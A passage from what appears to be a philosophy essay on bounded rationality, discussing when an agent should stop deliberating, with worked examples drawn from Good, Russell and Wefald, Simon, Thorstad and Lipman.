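All of the gain comes from the chance that the simulation will change what she does. If X were worth 14, she would take it whatever she learned about Y, so the simulation would be worth nothing, even though she would learn just as much about Y from it. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have the same reason to run the simulation in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine when she should stop predicting.

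Whether to pay for the simulation also depends on the selection rule. Someone who goes by the worst case would pay nothing for it, because she is sure of 10 if she takes X at once, while her worst result if she pays first is 10 minus the cost.

This might seem to support the reduction thesis, because running the simulation is an act like any other. The agent can predict its results, value them and compare it with stopping. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality. It maximises expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of thinking, which type I rationality ignores. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same idea for computer programs in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an act whose value comes from its effect on the program's later actions, minus the loss from the time it takes.

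But working out the value of the simulation takes effort too. Suppose we subtract 0.5 for the effort of the simulation and another 0.2 for the effort of the calculation above. If she does both, she can expect 10.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 9.9, which is less than she could expect from taking X immediately. She could first work out whether the calculation is worth doing, but that would take effort as well.

### Deciding how to decide

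This is the regress of deciding how to decide. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes it as a regress of higher-order decision problems that appears once we add cognitive limits to a model of rational choice. Each step is a legitimate decision problem, but solving it uses up resources. The Tortoise's regress, by contrast, would trouble even a reasoner with unlimited time.

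An agent can stop predicting once she finds an option that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. An agent who accepts anything worth at least 9.5 takes X without thinking about the simulation, but she keeps looking if her threshold is 12. Her choice therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and finding the best threshold would restart the regress.

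Russell and Wefald accept that a program can't calculate the exact value of every computation, so they use approximations. A simple one is to evaluate each computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but it can make the program stop too early. Suppose X is worth 10 and Y is worth 9 on average, and two separate checks will each raise or lower the estimate for Y by 0.8, with equal probability. After one check, the estimate is 9.8 or 8.2. Both are below 10, so either check alone is worth nothing and the program takes X. But there is a 1/4 chance that both checks would raise the estimate, bringing it to 10.6, so the pair is worth 0.15. If the checks take little enough time, the program should have run them. A better approximation would look two steps ahead, but it would take more computation.

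Economists face a related problem when they model people with limited powers of reasoning. It seems inconsistent to assume that such a person chooses the *best* way of deciding, since finding it may be harder than the original problem. Assuming that he uses the best procedure for choosing a procedure only moves the difficulty up a level. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) continues this regress transfinitely, beyond all the finite levels. According to Lipman, the result is a model of how the person perceives all his options, including every way of refining his own perceptions. In this model he "surely must choose the perceived best option", so it is consistent to assume that he does.

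In the simulation example, the agent's options would include taking X, running the simulation before choosing, deciding whether to run it, and so on. Once the list includes every way of deliberating further, he has already compared thinking more with his other options, so the objection that he should think more doesn't come from outside the model.

This ends the regress for an economist who wants to describe the agent consistently, but not for the agent, who can't work through infinitely many levels. Lipman's result concerns what the agent perceives as best, so the agent may also be wrong about which way of thinking would serve him. The construction still needs a selection rule at the top, since it assumes that he chooses the option he perceives as best.

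A reductionist could add the axiom "stop when another prediction would use up more value than it is expected to add". This seems right as a standard, and it fits the thesis better than a tie-break does, because it uses only predictions, values and the rule of taking the highest. By this standard, the agent who gives up 0.7 for the simulation has made a mistake. But the axiom can't be a complete procedure, because an agent who applied it to every step of her thinking, including the steps of applying it, would never act. At some point she has to stop without first predicting whether stopping is best. Evolution, habit or a programmer can set that point for her, and may set it well. The programmer may even have calculated where it should be, but the agent stops there without doing that calculation herself.
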